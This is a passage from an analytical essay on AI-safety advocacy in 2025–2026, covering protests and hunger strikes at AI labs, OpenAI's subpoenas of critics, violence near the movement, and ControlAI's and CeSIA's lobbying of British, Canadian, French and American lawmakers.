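Most street protests have asked for far more than a campaign like Johnston's would. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He wanted the company to stop developing dangerous AI and use its resources to halt the global race, and he wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. According to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, Anthropic had not responded publicly two weeks later. A few days after Reichstadter started, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days but did not get what he asked for.

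A sceptic had predicted in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* that the strike could not coerce the company and would attract attention only from people who already agreed. The sceptic was right about coercion, but the strikes got press coverage, and Trazzi went on to organise larger protests. In March 2026, nearly 200 people from his group, Stop the AI Race, and its allies marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, Futurism reported. They wanted the chief executives to commit publicly to a pause. On 11 July, hundreds marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*).

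No company paused. In June, however, Anthropic said that AI labs, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That is fairly close to Trazzi's 2025 request that DeepMind stop if the other companies did. A conditional promise is much easier for a company to make than a pause on its own, because no company falls behind its rivals. But nothing links Anthropic's statement to the protests, and the rapid progress of its models gave the company a separate reason to make it.

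Later protests brought in groups with other grievances. On 10 August, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. Police arrested 13 of them after two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the occupation as part of a campaign urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech", and one student spoke about jobs, drinking water and bought elections.

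On 20 October, a new organisation called Irreplaceable held walkouts in 50 cities and campuses. It demanded a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. About two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include National Nurses United, Public Citizen, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Such a coalition can reach many more people than a group concerned only with extinction. It also leans heavily to the left, which raises the risk of the partisan split that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US feared in 2023.

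More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better successors. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, joined the protest, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors and planned to release them with a ticket and a court date.

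Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another hunger strike there. Callender named eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could stop AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Other conditions were outside its control, such as a ratified treaty or a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours. The warning label comes closest to Johnston's idea of a demand, because Anthropic could meet it alone and anyone could check. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. On 2 December, the strike's tenth day, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between the movement's sense of urgency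 and its openness to drastic measures.

These crowds were small, but so were the Humane League's. The companies' refusal to pause probably has more to do with what they would lose by pausing than with the size of the crowds.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Campaigners who have no access to a company can still face legal demands and trouble getting insurance. In autumn 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Johnston, of the Midas Project, received a subpoena at home demanding the group's messages and documents about OpenAI's restructuring, including conversations with former employees and congressional offices. After the news coverage, insurance brokers refused to cover the group. Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively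 as intimidation.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics, and Kwon said Encode, another of the nonprofits, had sided with Musk early in the case. A sheriff had delivered a subpoena to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, which Kwon said was normal. But Calvin said OpenAI had also asked for his communications with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, which Encode had helped draft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin and Johnston both denied receiving Musk's money, and Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

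Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer. "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he wrote, "this doesn't seem great." He accepted that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

The best-known recipients of the subpoenas kept speaking out. A few months later, Johnston made the SB 53 complaint and Calvin publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework. Any smaller groups that decided to keep quiet would be much harder to spot.

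### Violence and the argument over rhetoric

Elmore said she had kicked Stop AI's founders, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, out of PauseAI for wanting to break the law. In late 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. OpenAI told staff to shelter in place that November after callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

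On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, Goldman reported. One read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and posted nothing more there. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

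Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed the movement's message. She agreed that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should expect some anxious young follower to act on that belief. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with groups that want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring people's concerns could itself lead to resentment and, in a few cases, violence. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, said nonviolent organising gave people "something other than violence to do".

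Weiss-Blatt and Sizemore could both be right about different people, and one attack is too little evidence to tell whether such groups cause more violence than they prevent. AI executives also talk about extinction, and Amodei and Altman both signed a public statement on the risk in 2023. If the message itself radicalises people, it can do so whether it comes from a campaigner or an executive.

The attack still hurt PauseAI US. Elmore was traveling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she ended up answering reporters' questions about a man she did not know.

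### Whether radicals help moderates

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, is the best-known experimental evidence on the radical flank effect. It reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the moderate group the same and varied whether the other group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence.

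Radical tactics made the moderates look less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them and supported them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. This counts against Elmore's hope that calling for a pause would make lesser measures look moderate, because PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics the experiments tested, though much milder than the violence in some of the descriptions.

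A British survey found a similar pattern with a real protest and real organisations, though the result was a correlation. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,415 people before and after a week in which the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

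The effect may be weaker in AI, because it depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for decades, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and reporters asked both about the same suspect. Earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest reduced support for the movement using it, so PauseAI could lose support over something it did not do.

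Public support is also only part of what moderates in AI safety need. The experiments measured what ordinary people thought of a moderate group, but a company can refuse to let evaluators in even if the public likes them.

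## How to approach lawmakers, and how to judge the results

A government could impose the pause that no company will begin alone, so many advocates focus on politicians. ControlAI and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) both brief policymakers about catastrophic risk, but they conduct these briefings very differently.

### ControlAI's four steps

Gabriel Alfour, who designed the Direct Institutional Plan, described it in February 2026 as four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets the public's attention with advertisements and politicians' attention with cold emails, then briefs the politicians in person. The evidence Alfour shares most is a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by company heads and leading academics. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers who hear about the risk already want to stay alive. Action is harder, since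 most lawmakers have little power alone and ControlAI has to find something for each to do.

Alfour said policy experts had warned ControlAI against this. They thought extinction and binding rules were too far outside the Overton window for politicians, and some recommended talking about "current issues" instead. He wrote that they were wrong. In little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign.

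He also credited the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords that January. In the first, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction and to prevent its development in Britain. In the second, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium.

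Alfour went on to accuse the AI safety community of inventing respectable alternatives to telling politicians the truth. Years earlier, he and Connor Leahy had similarly argued that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, even if every sentence they say is true. One reader replied that somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That seems right, as long as the campaigner admits to wanting $20 when asked.

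### What 112 signatures are worth

One critic counted about 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, roughly 5% of the 650 in the House of Commons. The other supporters sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the MPs at random. One, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or remarks about topics such as deepfakes and data centres. The critic doubted that any MP counted an AI takeover among their five main issues, and noted that the Lords debate five to ten subjects every working day.

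Alfour answered that the critic had mistaken an article about avoidance for a report on ControlAI's impact, and had overlooked the briefings and debates. His point was that experts had misjudged what politicians would listen to, and the figures support that fairly well. But he had also written that when funders kept asking why he did not run less contentious projects, he always answered, "Because they don't work!" The signatures cannot show that less contentious projects don't work, and Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of the kind Alfour dismisses.

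The British statement, which Schiønning and a co-author reproduce in full, is also milder than ControlAI's position. Its signatories say that scientists and company heads consider the risk of extinction a priority, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. They do not ask for a ban, so a politician could sign the statement while opposing the worldwide prohibition that ControlAI wants.

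Another reader argued that attention and information might be enough to get a signature, but that passing a law that costs companies a lot of money would require persuasion. Alfour replied that he was trying to build a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. Outsiders can use that series to check his progress.

### From statements to bills

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 British supporters, including 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. That summer it still described the total as "over 125", so recruitment may have slowed, but some supporters had started to do more than sign.

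Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went furthest. In March he tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

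More than 70 MPs and peers then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Fewer people signed the letter than the earlier statement, but it is better evidence because they asked for a ban.

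*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support a ban but left room for narrower measures against national security risks. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

Lake became more active than the critic had expected. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that he was due to call for binding rules and an international agreement in an evening debate on 26 October. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate that he would lead. But Lake was already the exception among the critic's five MPs, so we can infer little about the other four from his activity.

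### Canada and the United States

ControlAI's Canadian campaign has depended mostly on one person, Samuel Buteau, who in 2025 urged researchers at AI companies to speak out. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Buteau, writing as Ishual (2026), reported briefing over 135 Canadian lawmakers, almost a third of the parliament, since July 2025. By November 2026, more than 40 had publicly supported a statement. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, also credited the organization's work with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk.

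The Canadian statement, unlike the British one, calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one MP, Martin Champoux, as signing for all Bloc Québécois MPs. If the total includes each of them, it partly reflects a party's decision and is a poor guide to how many people Buteau convinced.

In the United States, ControlAI reports that it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and that constituents have sent over 195,000 messages to elected officials. Most of those briefings were for staff. Schiønning reported in May 2026 that little more than one full-time employee had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that over 400 lawmakers had been briefed across four countries by August.

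Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills to ban superintelligence had appeared in Britain and the United States by September. Members of both American parties backed an AI Kill Switch Act in July (Fortune, 2026). ControlAI drafted the British bill, but the number of briefings it gave in Washington does not show that it caused the American bills. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought in September that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November election.

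ControlAI keeps its message narrow. For example, it rejects moratoriums on data centres because they would not stop superintelligence. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks safety advocates need allies who care about jobs, children and surveillance, because Congress will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. The writer Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop extinction from its demands and damage the experts' credibility. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mostly agrees with McCoy and cites a poll in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. If voters care little about extinction, a lawmaker who signs ControlAI's statement has little to gain from fighting for it.

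### The bazooka and the useful assistant

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, called ControlAI's 112 supporters impressive, but he leans against copying the plan in France. He estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters to a single policymaker.

Segerie began with an approach he calls the bazooka, in which an advocate delivers a prepared message regardless of what the official needs, as though they will never meet again. He later learned to be a useful assistant, who asks what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and introduces people who can help. The advocate might point out in the note that a minister can safely support a measure because another official document already contains the same wording. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the advocate's real concern. By then the official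 trusts the advocate's advice and will listen to an explanation of the larger danger.

The choice depends on how many people influence AI policy. An advocate who offends one British MP in ten can still talk to the other 585. Segerie thinks three or four connected people in a French ministry may decide AI policy, so an advocate who offends one of them can lose a quarter of the audience or more. French legislators also have less to decide, because the European Union has already passed the main AI law and the president dominates the government. In Britain, prime ministers come from parliament, and pressure from ordinary MPs can force a government to act.

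CeSIA claims some specific results. While working on the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme in which companies answer questions about their safety practices, it pushed for questions on whistleblower protection and on the level at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. It also claims credit for a section on AI behaviours in a UNESCO draft on "red lines", meaning things AI should never do or be used for.

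These are small changes, and how much they matter depends partly on whether safety measures fail independently. Segerie compares the measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that three measures each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that a system is clever enough to defeat all three in the same way, the combined failure rate is at least 10%, and a fourth measure that it can also defeat won't bring the rate below that. Segerie thinks this helps explain why insiders are pleased to add one more measure while outsiders want to stop the whole race.

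### Objections to quiet advice

Someone who works closely with the same French organisations doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the outcomes it seemed to claim. Segerie agreed that his account could be read as claiming credit for them, and added that CeSIA had not attended most of the meetings that led to the larger achievements he listed.

The same critic's more serious complaint was that outsiders cannot criticise private advice, so bad advice may never be corrected. If only a few officials matter, one clumsy organisation can ruin relations with them for all the others without anyone finding out why. An adviser who wants another invitation also has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The critic still supported insider work, but wanted advisers to state openly what they believe and why. Segerie accepts that an adviser who never explains the real risks becomes a sycophant.

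Segerie measures CeSIA's success by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Alfour objects that officials mostly cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may only show that CeSIA has learned what officials like.

Access can also end when the people who granted it leave office. ControlAI had briefed the British prime minister's office by May 2026, but the country had a new prime minister by the end of July. ControlAI's supporters in parliament kept their seats, which is an advantage of approaching lawmakers, though it lasts only until the next election. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of British MPs, fell from more than 130 members to 49 after the 2024 election.

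### The Center for AI Policy

An organisation can also lose its funders. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that pressed Congress for strong safety legislation, ran out of money in 2025. While the group appealed for donations, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a series of posts on AI governance and argued for prioritising direct advocacy with legislators.

Readers of the posts offered several explanations for the loss. A government relations specialist who knew Green-Lowe said that opponents had used the press to link safety groups to their donors, which made federal policy work riskier for prominent funders. Small donations might reduce that problem. Another reader suspected that big funders avoid groups that might slow AI down, because many funders have invested in AI companies or are close to people who have. That reader was not confident, and acknowledged that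 Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the Center.

Nobody produced evidence to decide between these explanations. The Center's closure shows that an advocate can keep good relations with lawmakers and still depend on a handful of donors, but it does not show that lobbying Congress fails. The specialist expected the federal government to try to override state AI laws within a year, and thought this was a bad time to lose an experienced team.

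### Comparing campaigns

An advocate is more likely to deserve credit for a result if it came after the advocate's work, the decision-makers mention that work, and similar cases without such work ended differently.

The timing of lawmakers' support suggests that ControlAI's campaign influenced them. Schiønning found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk before the campaign began in December 2024. Politicians have also described their ties to ControlAI. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Hunt opened his debate by thanking it for its support, and Sobel wrote that he had joined its coalition. Politicians often thank campaigners out of politeness, so a bill that ControlAI drafted is stronger evidence of its influence.

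Schiønning also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. He and his co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declared the conflict of interest. They put ControlAI at about 94 parliamentarians a year, among the fastest. That total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, however, while the total for the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, covers only MPs. Counting MPs alone, Schiønning's figures give a different ranking:

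| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. This is still a good result for about three staff who started without contacts. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days, and about 200,000 people wrote letters for the Big Ask. But unlike the Big Ask, ControlAI has not won a law.

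Schiønning also estimates that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if ControlAI met all 650 MPs and they signed at that rate, it would have about 315 supporters, just short of a majority. The real number would probably be lower, since the MPs who accept a meeting are likely to be the most receptive.

ControlAI could get better evidence by choosing half of the unbriefed MPs at random, briefing them first, and comparing what the two halves do over the next six months. CeSIA cannot do this because three or four officials are too few to compare. It could instead keep dated copies of its proposals and publish them once the official text is out, so that others can see what changed.

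### Laws that lasted and orders that did not

Several people and groups can plausibly claim credit for SB 53, California's safety-framework law. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored it, Encode helped draft it, and Anthropic endorsed it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, then asked a group of experts for advice. Insiders can point to the experts and the lighter requirements, while outsiders can reply that the fight over SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate. Wiener's success with the second bill suggests that the content mattered, but the politics had also changed, and two bills are not enough to separate these explanations.

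Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insider strategy with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and credits advocates working within regulatory bodies with promoting the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Advocates can easily win an order from a friendly president, but the next president can easily cancel it. A law usually takes longer to undo because legislators have to vote again, though the EU's retreat shows that companies and governments can keep fighting a law after it passes.

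President Trump cancelled his predecessor's government oversight of AI, but by September 2026 his administration had its own process for reviewing frontier models before wide release. Civil society groups were asking it to disclose the rules, according to IAPP. Earlier insiders may have helped by making such reviews familiar, but that would be very hard to prove.

### When the companies ask for limits

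In September 2026, company leaders began to sound more like the campaigners. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball warned that a real loss of control was possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within days, according to Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for federal legislation.

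The timing suggests that the Hugging Face break-in and the rapid improvement of the companies' models prompted the leaders to speak up, more than either kind of advocate did. The leaders spoke up within weeks of the break-in, whereas campaigners had demanded a pause since 2023 and safety staff had worked inside the companies for longer. Pachocki justified his warning by the state of safety research, which is slight evidence that the insiders who do that research had some influence.

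Critics doubt the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said technology companies have long announced one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reported. Care2 complained that the companies proposed to regulate themselves with evaluators they chose. OpenAI said it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, which governments did not yet require. Ball admitted that the company did not yet have such a policy.

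If a company says it wants a worldwide slowdown but opposes a state audit, that is a bad sign, because an audit would cost it far less than a slowdown and would not require it to stop development. The company could still be sincere and object because the audit binds it alone. Supporting a specific bill that its own lobbyists could otherwise block would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than another essay.

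The Trump administration was unmoved, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. The companies' statements may still help ControlAI in its briefings. In February, Alfour had complained that the 2023 statement he showed to lawmakers was getting old and that its signatories had become less explicit since. By September, several company leaders had made newer statements that he could show lawmakers.
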